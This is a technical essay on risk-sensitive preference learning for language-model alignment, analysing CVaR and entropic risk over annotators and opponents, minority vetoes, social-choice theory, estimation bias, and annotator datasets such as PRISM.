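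Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and there are two possible answers, one with the grant and one without. Against a random draw from the two, the answer without the grant wins 3/4 of the time among high-income users and 1/4 of the time among the rest. For the answer with the grant, these rates are reversed. None of the four risk measures can rank the answer with the grant higher, because the other answer has the same two possible win rates and gives the higher one to more people. At best, a more cautious measure makes the two answers tie. Averaging benefits instead of win rates would correctly favor the answer with the grant if, say, each high-income user gained 1 from leaving out the grant and each low-income user lost 10. The problem here is the use of win rates, which a more cautious measure doesn't fix.

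The list of opponents also affects how intense a preference looks. If we add a response D that everybody ranks just below C, such as a slightly worse copy of it, A's win rate becomes 7/8 with the majority and 1/8 with the minority, while C's becomes 5/8 with both. Choosing A over C now raises the majority's win rate by 1/4 and lowers the minority's by 1/2, so the CVaR threshold rises from $2s$ to $3s$. C scores higher than A even on the plain average once the minority exceeds one third, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C.

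*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) discusses this weakness in connection with the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its win rate against a random rival. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses in exactly this way. According to the paper, the rule tends to favour broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, and D shows how much that can depend on what else is in the list. Language models often produce near-copies, so a designer should decide how to draw the opponents before setting $\alpha$ or $\tau$.

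### The minority veto

The usual objection to worst-case rules is that they give a tiny group a veto. Its members may annotate carelessly, hold extreme views, or vote strategically.

If 1% of annotators in the 60/40 example rank B first, A second and C last, C's worst-group win rate falls from 1/2 to 1/6, the same as A's and B's, and the target policy goes back to the reference policy. The same happens with any pool of annotators in which each response is somebody's last choice. The worst-case rule may therefore have no effect on the contested prompts where it is supposed to help.

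One rule in *DARC* (2026), a method that chooses among several sampled responses, lets any single scorer veto a response by rating it high-risk. That may be sensible for dangerous instructions, where a false alarm does little harm, but it makes less sense for tone or politics. Developers also know least about small groups. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) warns that dividing annotators too finely leaves sparse data, and the minimum over many noisy estimates will often be low by chance.

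The simplest reply is to use a level between the average and the worst case. With the extra 1% included, CVaR at $\alpha = 0.25$ gives C 0.49 and leaves A and B at 1/6. CVaR at this level also caps the weight of the 1% at 4%. Economists have proposed the same compromise. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes a criterion of maximising the average welfare of the worst-off $\alpha$ share. This criterion lies between the utilitarian average and the philosopher John Rawls's priority for the worst-off.

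A cap on weight does not distinguish an unusual preference from a mistaken label. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) handles the two separately. It first fits the reward with an estimator that allows for flipped votes, then calculates CVaR.

Mixing a cautious measure with the average is another option. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) does this with the mean and CVaR across groups. If a designer uses the worst case as the cautious part and gives it weight $\kappa$, the original example picks C when

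$$\kappa > \frac{1-2s}{2-2s}.$$

This threshold is 0.17 for a 40% minority and 0.47 for a 5% minority, and it never exceeds one half. So when $\kappa$ is above one half, any minority can change the choice, which restores the veto. At $\kappa = 0.25$, a minority must make up more than a third of the population to change the choice.

A designer can also ignore groups below some minimum size. This rule is easy to explain, but with a 5% minimum, a group of 4.9% has no influence while a group of 5.1% has a veto. The result also depends on how people are grouped, since a 40% minority is ignored if someone divides it into ten groups of 4%. CVaR over individual people avoids this problem because it depends only on how many people get each outcome.

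None of these replies deals with strategic voting. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists as unsolved the problem of protecting minority values without enabling targeted manipulation. Averaging is also open to manipulation, since Siththaranjan and colleagues show that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences under ordinary preference learning.

### The egalitarian rule in social choice theory

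Social choice theorists, who study how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, have long argued about whether to maximise the position of the worst-off. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, take the egalitarian side, following the economist Amartya Sen. They point out that fitting one reward model weights each group's preferences by the group's size, and they prove a lower bound on the distance between that reward and a group's own reward. The bound rises as the group gets smaller or its preferences more distinctive. This is a good reason to worry about minorities, but it doesn't by itself show that the worst-off group should have all the weight.

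The economist John Harsanyi thought it should not. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975, online 2014), he argues that always maximising the minimum leads to absurd decisions. He also argues that people choosing rules for society without knowing their own place in it would maximise expected utility. His 1955 theorem derives a sum of individual utilities from axioms about rational choice, and *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses it to justify learning a reward that adds up users' utilities. This is a serious argument for averaging utilities, but standard preference learning in effect averages win rates. The Pell Grant case therefore doesn't refute Harsanyi, nor does his theorem justify the usual training method.

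*The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (Fleurbaey and Tungodden, 2010) shows why a middle position is hard to find. Anyone who denies that a tiny gain to enough well-off people can justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off, and who accepts that copying the whole population should change nothing, has to accept the maximin rule. Under that rule, a tiny gain to the worst-off justifies a substantial sacrifice by any number of other people.

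All four risk measures pass the copying test because they depend only on population shares. Under CVaR and entropic risk, at every setting short of the worst case, tiny gains to everyone else therefore outweigh the losses if the people who lose are a small enough share. The level determines how gains to one group are weighed against losses to the other, but it cannot remove the dilemma.

Breaking ties more carefully doesn't fix the worst-case rule. When options tie on how the worst-off fare, *leximin* compares them on the second worst-off, and so on. *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off* (Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne) describes leximin as giving absolute priority to the worse off. In the three-way tie that the extra 1% created, if leximin counts each group as one unit, it picks B because two of the three groups rank B first, even though B is the last choice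 of 59% of people. If it counts individuals, it picks C because the fewest people rank C last.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats population weighting, equal weighting and max-min as different normative priorities. It suggests that in high-stakes settings, choosing among them may need participatory or institutional justification and should not rest only on predictive performance. The same applies to choosing $\alpha$ and $\tau$, because they determine how large a minority has to be before a model accommodates it.

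### Annotators outside or opponents outside

A designer who applies risk measures to both annotators and opponents must choose which measure to apply first. Applying the annotator measure last, as in the loss of Horwitz and colleagues, makes the policy robust to opponents within each annotator group and then robust across groups. The reverse order combines the groups separately for each opponent and then combines the opponents.

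The table gives the values of A, B and C in the 60/40 example under both orders.

| Over annotators | Over opponents | Annotators outside (A, B, C) | Opponents outside (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 0.57, 0.43, 0.50 | 0.57, 0.43, 0.50 |
| Worst case | Average | 0.17, 0.17, 0.50 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.17 |
| Average | Worst case | 0.30, 0.20, 0 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.40 |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.5$ | CVaR, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.13, 0, 0.17 | 0.20, 0, 0.07 |
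| Worst case | Worst case | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Entropic, $\tau = 5$ | Entropic, $\tau = 5$ | 0.24, 0.17, 0.20 | 0.24, 0.17, 0.20 |

Horwitz and colleagues correctly say in Appendix D.4 that the order is generally a modelling choice. They then wrongly claim both that the two orders agree whenever at least one measure is an expectation and that the result is then the ordinary risk-neutral one. With the worst case over annotators and an average over opponents, C scores 1/2 in one order, but in the other it ties with the other two responses at 1/6. The two orders also give different values with an average over annotators and the worst case over opponents. Neither combination gives the risk-neutral values in either order.

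The difference is large enough to affect training. The worst-group rule with annotators outside produces the policy that answers C 93% of the time. With opponents outside and the same settings, the rule leaves the policy unchanged, with a probability of one third for each answer.

The reason is that the adversary from the background section chooses a group at a different point in each order. With annotators outside, it must choose before the opponent is drawn. Each group ranks C above one rival and below another, so neither choice pushes C below 1/2. With opponents outside, it chooses after the opponent is drawn, so it can pick the majority when C meets A and the minority when C meets B, and C loses both contests. When annotators have fixed rankings, putting opponents outside gives a response credit only for beating opponents that *everyone* ranks lower. That could help filter out plainly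 bad answers, but it gives no guidance where groups disagree.

*Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (Barak and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) studies the same issue for a facility that several people want close to home. If two people live two kilometres apart and a coin flip decides whose home gets the facility, each expects to travel one kilometre, so the maximum expected cost is 1. But one of them always travels two kilometres, so the expected maximum cost is 2. The expected maximum is never smaller than the maximum expected cost. For win rates the sign is flipped, so averaging first and being cautious afterwards never gives a lower value than the reverse order, as in the table.

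The order of combination makes no difference when both measures are averages or both are worst cases, but it can matter when both are CVaR, even at the same level. With $\alpha = 0.5$ for both, response C ranks first if the outer measure is over annotators, and response A ranks first if it is over opponents. A developer who reports only "CVaR at 0.5 over annotators and opponents" has therefore not specified which response the training favours.

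*Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems* (2025) proves that applying a convex, monotone measure to several convex risks gives another convex risk, whichever source of uncertainty is on the inside, so mathematical convenience doesn't settle the choice of order. Economists haven't settled it either. *Assessing risky social situations* describes three competing approaches to welfare under risk and no consensus. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), which studies when an AI tool should ask for clarification, explicitly chooses to measure welfare over realised outcomes rather than people's expectations.

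A designer could also average the results of the two orders. *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty* shows that, for a common index of inequality, taking the lowest average over a set of weights can represent such mixtures. For the worst-group rule in the example, the mixture gives C 1/3 and leaves A and B at 1/6, so the policy answers C 73% of the time.

For most uses, putting annotators outside seems the better default because it requires each group to be reasonably well served overall, and a compromise can meet that standard.

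### When the order makes no difference

Two expectations commute because an average of averages is the same in either order, provided the opponents are drawn independently of the annotators. Two worst cases commute because both orders give the value for the worst combination of group and opponent. In the example, this value is zero for every response, since each one loses to some opponent in some group.

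Entropic risk also commutes when both measures use the same $\tau$ and the draws are independent. The outer exponential cancels the inner logarithm, and both orders reduce to

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\log \mathbb{E}_{w,\,y''}\Big[e^{-\tau\, p(y \succ y'' \mid x, w)}\Big].$$

This cancellation fails when the values of $\tau$ differ. Finance has a closely related result about risk measured in stages over time. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) reports that, among convex measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes and satisfy a technical condition, only entropic risk with a constant $\tau$ stays consistent from one stage to the next. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) includes the expectation and the worst case as the two ends of the same family, so the three exceptions are all entropic risk, with $\tau$ at zero, at infinity or in between.

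The drawback is that a measure from this family treats every pair of annotator and opponent as one draw from a single pool. In that pool, a third of pairs are ties for every response, because each response is sometimes compared with itself. C loses another third of pairs, while A loses only $\tfrac{2}{3}s$, which is less than a third for any minority. Since A loses less often and wins more often, no shared $\tau$ can put C ahead. At $\tau = 5$, A scores 0.24 and C scores 0.20. If the designer averages over opponents and keeps $\tau = 5$ for annotators only, C scores 0.50 and A scores 0.34. To find the compromise in this example, the designer needs a combination for which the order matters, and must then choose the order.

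## Theory: what data a risk measure needs

The examples so far treated each annotator's win rates as known. But a preference dataset contains only votes, usually one per person on each pair and often with no record of who cast them.

### Noise and faction look alike

A pooled preference of 0.6 for $y$ can come from wavering annotators, who each pick $y$ 60% of the time, or from split ones, of whom 60% always pick $y$ and 40% never do. Let $p_w$ be the probability that annotator $w$ picks $y$. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.25$ over $p_w$ is 0.6 if the annotators waver and 0 if they are split, because in a split group the quarter of annotators with the lowest $p_w$ never pick $y$.

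In both cases, a single vote from a random annotator favours $y$ with probability 0.6. Ten votes from ten different people also have the same distribution in both cases, so adding annotators gives a more precise estimate of the 60% but doesn't distinguish the cases. Applying the risk measure to the raw votes doesn't help either. The worst quarter of the votes are all zeros in both cases, so CVaR is 0 even when everyone mildly prefers $y$.

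Horwitz and colleagues run into this problem in their sample bound for entropic risk. Their estimator averages $e^{-\tau z}$ over single votes $z$, each 0 or 1, but the risk measure needs $e^{-\tau p}$, where $p$ is the preference probability. They notice the difference, but bound only the estimator's distance from its own limit. With one opponent, $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 5$, that limit is $-\frac{1}{5}\ln(0.4 + 0.6e^{-5}) \approx 0.18$, while the correct value is 0.6. Collecting more votes doesn't close this gap, although they claim in Lemma 22 that it shrinks to zero. Averaging the votes on each pair before taking the exponential would fix this, but it requires several votes per pair or a model that predicts the vote share.

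Annotator risk needs repeated judgements from the same person. If people judge a pair twice, independently, wavering annotators give the same answer both times 52% of the time, and split ones always do. The share who pick $y$ both times is the average of $p_w^2$, which, together with the average of $p_w$, gives the variance of $p_w$. But a few repeats are too few to estimate each person's $p_w$ reliably. With four votes each, some wavering annotators will reject $y$ three or four times by chance, and in a large population of them CVaR at 0.25 of the tallies averages about 0.30, when the true value is 0.6. With 100 votes each it is still only 0.54.

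Annotators won't answer the same question 100 times, so the repeats have to be different but similar prompts. This assumes that a person's tastes carry over between prompts. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* questions this assumption because preferences depend heavily on context and people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

Group labels make the task easier, because a group's average can be estimated from anonymous votes by its members. But small groups supply few votes. A 5% group casts about five of every 100 votes, so if its true rate is 0.6, the standard error is 0.22. Reducing the error to 0.05 takes 96 votes from that group, or about 1,900 votes per pair if the developer doesn't oversample it. A reward model can reduce the number of votes needed by learning from similar prompts.

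### What ordinary training recovers

Siththaranjan and colleagues use *hidden context* for anything that affects a vote but is not an input to the reward model. This includes the annotator's identity, the labelling instructions and even the day of the week. Their Theorem 3.1 proves the earlier result that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, or average win rate, whatever the hidden context. Besides unlimited data and a flexible reward model, it assumes that all pairs are equally common. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows why the result holds. Apart from a small regularisation term, the fitted reward $\hat u$ satisfies

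$$\sum_b \sigma\big(\hat u(a) - \hat u(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a \succ b).$$

Training therefore adjusts the scores until each response's predicted average win rate matches its observed one, and a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score.

They also prove that the Borda count equals a response's average percentile in the annotators' own rankings. A percentile records how many responses a person likes less, but not by how much. If each response's utility is a fixed average plus independent noise with the same distribution for every response, Theorem 3.2 guarantees, under a mild extra condition, that the fitted reward still ranks responses by average utility. Factions usually violate the same-distribution assumption, because people's utilities vary more for a divisive response than for a bland one.

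The reward model's ranking can be wrong even when the majority prefers the option with higher average utility in every pair. Suppose 60% of people value A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, while 40% value B at 2, C at 1 and A at 0. The average utilities are 6 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C, and the majority preferences follow the same order. But the Borda count is 0.57 for A and 0.63 for B, so the reward model ranks B first.

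A better algorithm can't solve the problem in general. Theorem 3.4 shows that every deterministic method gets the ranking by average utility wrong for some population, even with unlimited comparisons. In the Pell Grant example, leaving out the grant has an average effect of −1.2 with the earlier gains and losses, but +0.6 if each low-income user loses only 1. The votes are identical in both cases, so any method must give both populations the same ranking.

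Votes labelled by annotator are enough for a risk measure over annotators' win rates. A risk measure over how much people gain or lose also needs ratings or some other evidence of intensity, because votes give only an order of preference.

### Learning the spread with anchor labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of utilities for each response instead of one score. A developer can then apply a risk measure to that range, and in their experiments this made the reward model less likely to favour harmful answers to jailbreak prompts. In one version each utility is normally distributed with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$, so that

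$$p(y \succ y') = \Phi\left(\frac{r - r'}{\sqrt{s^2 + s'^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The formula treats the two utilities as independent, as if different people had judged the two responses. It therefore can't separate wavering from faction on a single pair. It can detect a response whose win rates stay unusually close to one half against both strong and weak rivals.

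Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that even this is incomplete. Preference probabilities stay the same when a constant is added to every mean, or when all means and standard deviations are multiplied by the same positive number. For example, means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 give a 76% win rate, and so do means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10.

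A change of units affects the two main risk measures differently. The CVaR of a normal utility is $r$ minus a fixed multiple of $s$, so changing the units does not change the ranking of responses. Entropic risk is $r - \tau s^2/2$, and multiplying every utility by $c$ has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying $\tau$ by $c$. A setting such as $\tau = 5$ is therefore meaningful only if the units are fixed.

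Annotators compare responses only within a prompt, so the units could also differ between prompts, and we could not tell from the votes which prompts divide people most. Once the units and zero point are fixed, a prompt with $n$ responses has $2n - 2$ unknowns but only $n(n-1)/2$ win rates. With fewer than four responses, the win rates alone can't determine the spreads, so the model has to rely on patterns learned from other prompts.

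Fang and colleagues add two yes-or-no labels for each response, which record whether its utility exceeds a low threshold $t_1$ and a high threshold $t_2$. Together the labels amount to "bad", "normal" or "good". If a share $q_k$ of judgements puts the response above $t_k$, let $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$. Then

$$s = \frac{t_2 - t_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = t_1 + s\,z_1.$$

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and that 84% of judgements put one response above the low threshold and 16% put it above the high one. Its utility then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the shares for another response are 69% and 31%, its mean is also 0 but its standard deviation is 2. Direct comparisons of the two responses would split evenly and would not reveal this difference in spread. One threshold would not be enough, because stretching all utilities around it would leave every label and every vote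 unchanged.

Their training loss adds the error on these three classes to the usual preference loss, and their method beat the baselines on four datasets with split votes. The labels came from an external reward model or from judges whose scores they combined into one number per response. Such a number doesn't show how much people differ, although the theorem assumes that each label reflects a random draw from the response's utilities. The better results therefore don't show that the fitted variance measures human disagreement. For annotator risk, the labels should come from a sample of the people concerned, who would also need to mean roughly the same thing by "good". Assuming that a response's utilities are normally distributed is also a strong assumption, because two opposed factions would produce a distribution with two peaks.

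### Pairwise calibration without group labels

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* avoids the need for annotator identities or groups by training several reward models, each with a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the weighted share of reward models that score $y$ higher equals the share of annotators who prefer $y$. An approximate version allows the squared difference between the two shares to average up to $\varepsilon$.

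A small set of reward models can be enough. If a developer could copy the preferences of $k$ randomly chosen annotators, the expected squared error would be at most $1/(4k)$, so with 25 copies it would be at most 0.01. The paper proves that a set whose size grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ always exists, but that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for one prompt with known vote shares. In practice, the paper builds the set by adding one reward model at a time, fitting each to the remaining error. On four datasets, two to four models often matched held-out vote shares better than any single deterministic reward model could.

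Calibration helps represent disagreement, but it is not enough to measure annotator risk. The paper states that infinitely many mixtures of annotators can produce the same vote shares. Suppose there are three responses, and half the population ranks A over B over C while the other half ranks them in reverse. Every pair splits evenly, and worst-group annotator risk picks B, the compromise that everyone ranks second. Now suppose half ranks B over A over C and the other half ranks C over A over B. Every pair still splits evenly, but the compromise is A. A set of reward models that copies either population is perfectly calibrated to both, so it could lead to the wrong compromise.

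Small minorities may also go unrepresented. Leaving out a minority of share $s$ changes any vote share by at most $s$, and so adds at most $s^2$ to the squared error. A set with $\varepsilon = 0.0025$ can therefore omit a 5% minority entirely. The paper also gives a way to remove reward models that disagree with the population unusually often. This makes sense for filtering out extreme views, but the removed models may represent the people whom annotator risk is supposed to protect.

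### What each position needs

| Risk over | The data must contain | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Several votes or scored responses per prompt, or labels that sort prompts into strata | One unlucky vote looks like a hard prompt |
| Responses | Several sampled responses per prompt, scored on a common scale | Rare harmful answers go unseen |
| Annotators | Identities with repeated judgements, or group labels with enough votes per group | Noise looks like faction |
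| Opponents | Several opponents per response, with a vote share or predicted probability for each | A chance loss looks like a strong opponent |

Strata are broad classes of prompts, grouped for example by level of potential harm. Averaging within a stratum removes much of the noise but also hides bad prompts in an otherwise good stratum.

Opponents are the easiest of the four to sample if the developer already has a preference model, because a language model can generate more of them and the preference model can judge each comparison. Human annotators are much scarcer. The three human-labelled datasets in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* average 4.0, 3.5 and 7.6 annotators per pair, so the worst quarter of the annotators for a single pair is one or two people.

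### Eight draws and an optimistic tail

Even with the right kind of data, a small sample gives a biased estimate of the tail. Suppose a response's win rates against different opponents are uniform between 0 and 1, and the developer draws eight opponents. CVaR at 0.25 then uses the lowest two win rates, and CVaR at 0.125 uses only the lowest.

The expected values of the lowest two of eight uniform draws are 1/9 and 2/9. The estimate at $\alpha = 0.25$ is therefore 0.167 on average, against a true value of 0.125. At $\alpha = 0.125$ it is 0.111, against 0.0625. With $m$ draws, and $\alpha m$ a whole number, the expected error is

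$$\frac{1-\alpha}{2(m+1)}.$$

Getting within 10% of the true value takes about 30 draws at $\alpha = 0.25$ and about 70 at $\alpha = 0.125$.

The error changes the policy because it favours erratic responses; an equal error in every response's estimate would have no effect. A response whose win rate is always 15% has no sampling error, while the uniform response scores 0.042 too high on average. The steady response has the higher true CVaR at 0.25, but the uniform response has the higher average estimate. With $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.042 multiplies the uniform response's odds by about 1.5.

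Horwitz and colleagues nevertheless assign CVaR a bias of exactly zero. Their argument uses a standard formula, which with higher values as better is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - Z,\, 0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best threshold $\eta$ is the cut-off for the worst $\alpha$ share. For any $\eta$ fixed in advance, the sample average in this formula is unbiased. In the uniform example, fixing $\eta$ at the true cut-off of 0.25 gives an average estimate of 0.125, the correct value. Their Proposition 8 wrongly extends this claim to a threshold chosen from the same draws. The maximum of several noisy quantities is on average at least as high as the largest of their true values, so choosing the threshold this way raises the average estimate to 0.167. They acknowledge a finite-sample bias of order $1/m$ in a footnote, but their later results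 still assume zero bias.

Choosing the threshold from separate draws removes the optimism, but the estimate is still inaccurate. If the threshold is the second-lowest of eight other draws, the estimate averages 0.089, which is too low. A cautious designer may prefer an underestimate, although this method doubles the number of draws. Reusing a threshold from earlier in training is harder, because each response has its own threshold and a language model seldom produces the same long response twice.

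### The bias of entropic risk and its correction

Entropic risk has a similar bias. Let $g = e^{-\tau Z}$, with true mean $G$ and sample mean $\bar g$ over $m$ draws. The estimate is $-\frac{1}{\tau}\ln \bar g$. Expanding the logarithm around $G$ gives

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\ln \bar g \approx -\frac{1}{\tau}\ln G - \frac{\bar g - G}{\tau G} + \frac{(\bar g - G)^2}{2\tau G^2}.$$

The middle term averages to zero, and the average of $(\bar g - G)^2$ is the variance of $g$ divided by $m$. The bias is therefore about

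$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{2\tau m\, G^2}.$$

This bias is never negative, so estimates of entropic risk are also optimistic in small samples. For uniform win rates, $\tau = 5$ and eight draws, the estimate is on average about 0.02 above the true value of 0.32. At the same settings, the general upper bound in Horwitz and colleagues' Proposition 7 has a leading term of 68, which is too large to be useful because win rates cannot exceed 1.

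Estimation errors are much larger when failures are rare. A response that always beats 95% of opponents and always loses to the other 5% has an entropic value of 0.58 at $\tau = 5$. Two thirds of batches of eight opponents contain none that beat it, and those batches give an estimate of 1. The average estimate across all batches is 0.79.

More training doesn't remove a bias that recurs at every step. Horwitz and colleagues therefore keep a running estimate $\xi$ of the bias in the gradient. At each step they calculate a new estimate $\hat b$ from the formula above, using the draws they already have, and update

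$$\xi \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,\xi + \gamma\,\hat b.$$

The method subtracts $\xi$ from the gradient before updating the policy. It is called a two-timescale method because the rate $\gamma$ is much larger than the policy's step size, which lets the estimate keep up with the policy while still averaging out noise between batches. In theory, this reduces the remaining bias for entropic risk from order $1/m$ to order $1/m^2$ without extra samples. For CVaR the correction is zero, so the error from a fitted threshold remains.

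The sign of the bias estimate $\hat b$ needs care in an implementation. The paper's gradient contains minus the risk-adjusted win rate, so an optimistic win rate makes the gradient's bias negative. The $\hat b$ printed in the main text is positive for entropic risk, and subtracting it would double the bias.

In a small simulated game with Bradley–Terry preferences, the squared distance from the solution at $m = 15$ levelled off at about $10^{-4}$ without the correction and about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ with it. This is a fiftyfold improvement, but the uncorrected policy was already close to the solution, at a distance of about 0.01. The advantage had almost disappeared by $m = 130$.

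The correction works poorly in the rare-failure example because a batch with no failures has zero sample variance and so gets no correction. Averaged over all batches, the correction with the right sign is about 0.03, which removes only an eighth of the 0.22 bias. The approximation behind it needs enough draws for failures to appear regularly. When harm is rare, a good estimate requires more draws or a deliberate search for the bad cases.

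### How the sample bounds grow with caution

Horwitz and colleagues also bound the error from learning preferences from $n$ recorded comparisons. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the KL divergence between the ideal policy and the learned one is at most a constant times

$$\frac{M^2 \log(|\mathcal{Y}|/\delta)}{(\beta - 2\bar\lambda)^2\, n}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible responses, $M$ limits how much the adversary can multiply any outcome's weight, and $\bar\lambda$ measures how far the risk measure distorts the game. The error falls in proportion to $1/n$, as it does without a risk measure.

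For CVaR, $M$ is $1/\alpha$, so the factor due to caution is $1/\alpha^2$, which is 16 at $\alpha = 0.25$ and 64 at $\alpha = 0.125$. (The paper's formula is $1/(1-\alpha)^2$ because $1-\alpha$ is the tail share in that part of the paper.) For entropic risk, the paper's factor is $e^{4\tau}$, which is about 485 million at $\tau = 5$.

These are upper limits, and the entropic one is probably very loose. On the list of four outcomes in the background section, CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ and entropic risk at $\tau = 5$ both gave 0.45, yet their factors are 4 and 485 million. With outcomes between 0 and 1, the entropic adversary cannot multiply a weight by more than $e^{\tau}$, which suggests a factor nearer $e^{2\tau}$, or about 22,000 at $\tau = 5$. The entropic bound also relies on the faulty lemma about raw votes, so it applies to win rates only after the repair described above.

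The bound holds only if $\beta$ is greater than $2\bar\lambda$. For small $\tau$, the paper estimates $\bar\lambda$ as $\tau d^2/4$, where $d$ is the largest possible gap between two responses' average win rates against the same mix of opponents. If $\beta = 0.1$ and $d = 0.5$, $\tau$ must be below 0.8. If the same estimate held at $\tau = 5$, a value the paper uses in its experiments, $d$ would have to be below 0.2.

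The number of possible responses, $|\mathcal{Y}|$, is an even bigger obstacle. Only its logarithm appears in the theorem, but the paper's discussion of future work gives the dependence in the analysis as $|\mathcal{Y}|^3$. This factor is 1,000 for ten candidate responses, and for free text it is too large for any dataset to offset.

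## Surveys and field evidence: who disagrees and who is harmed

The theory sections used two or three groups of annotators with fixed rankings, which simplifies how real annotators behave. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides one of the richest public records of real annotators, with ratings from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries.

### What PRISM recorded

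Each PRISM participant filled in a survey about their background and values, then had up to six conversations with language models on topics of their own choosing. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100, and the top-scoring model continued the conversation. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models and 68,371 scored responses, or about 46 scores per person, each linked to an ID and a profile.

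In the survey, people largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed on whether it matters that a model shares their values, which had an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

Kirk and colleagues also tested how the choice of annotators affects everyone else. They repeatedly drew a panel of participants, let the panel choose the model it rated highest on average, and used real ratings to calculate how well that model suited other people. In the US sample, panels of 100 white people tended to choose models that the whole population rated higher than the choices of representative panels, but non-white participants did worse under the white panels. The most popular model in the US was a participant's top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others, compared with 25%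 expected by chance.

Because PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, few of them judged answers to the same question. Exceptions included 14 people, half of them religious, who asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed within such clusters, but each person saw at most four of the 21 models, so some of the difference may come from which answers they saw. PRISM is better suited to estimating one person's tastes across many prompts than to measuring how a population splits on one pair of responses.

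### The annotator pool and the handling of dissent

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, trained models on ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Each person read gender-related prompts with answers from an uncensored model, and rated five answers for five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, on a five-point scale.

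About three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases. A 4 and a 5 count as disagreement, so this figure can be high even when raters nearly agree. If three people each chose at random between the same two neighbouring points, their ratings would differ 75% of the time.

Some of the disagreement followed group lines. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These figures come from an ordinal regression, so they are probably changes in odds, not in points on the scale. But people within each group also disagreed. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between 0.33 and 0.44 within every group tested. A risk measure over demographic groups would miss much of this disagreement.

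Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models with DPO on feedback from different groups. Women's feedback produced less toxic models than men's, and feedback from liberal and white participants produced more emotionally aware models than feedback from conservative and Black participants. The gaps were 3 to 5 percentage points. The language model GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, so the results show that the choice of annotators changes the trained model, but not that one group's feedback is better. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might well score higher by those participants' own standards.

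The handling of disagreement made a larger difference:

| Ratings used for training | Labels per answer | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | About 3 | −0.242 |
| The average, rounded | 1 | −0.229 |
| The majority vote | 1 | −0.158 |
| The first rater's only | 1 | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | 1, for about 15% of answers | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal and that majority voting suppresses minority views. The first conclusion is plausible, but the table is weak evidence for the second. Averaging also erases who dissented, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating and much better than using the first rater's score, with the same number of labels. Much of the benefit may therefore come from less noisy labels that keep some information about intensity. The model trained on unanimous ratings may have done poorly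 because it had only about 260 of the 1,761 answers to train on. A lower average toxicity score also does not show whether the worst-served group was any happier.

### When several answers are acceptable

A split vote can also come from people who don't object to either answer. Suppose 100 people would each accept either A or B but have to choose one, and 60 choose A. The pooled preference for A is 0.6, the same as if the other 40 found A offensive. Applying a risk measure to annotators would favor a compromise that nobody in this group needs.

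In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each response to a prompt as acceptable or not and to explain why, rather than forcing them to choose one. The 107 prompts were based on local online discussions. Each had three responses and was judged by three people. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses each had the support of two or more judges, so picking a single winner would discard a response that most judges accepted.

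The 79% is close to what random acceptance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted each one at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The statistic therefore doesn't show that the extra responses were good in their own right.

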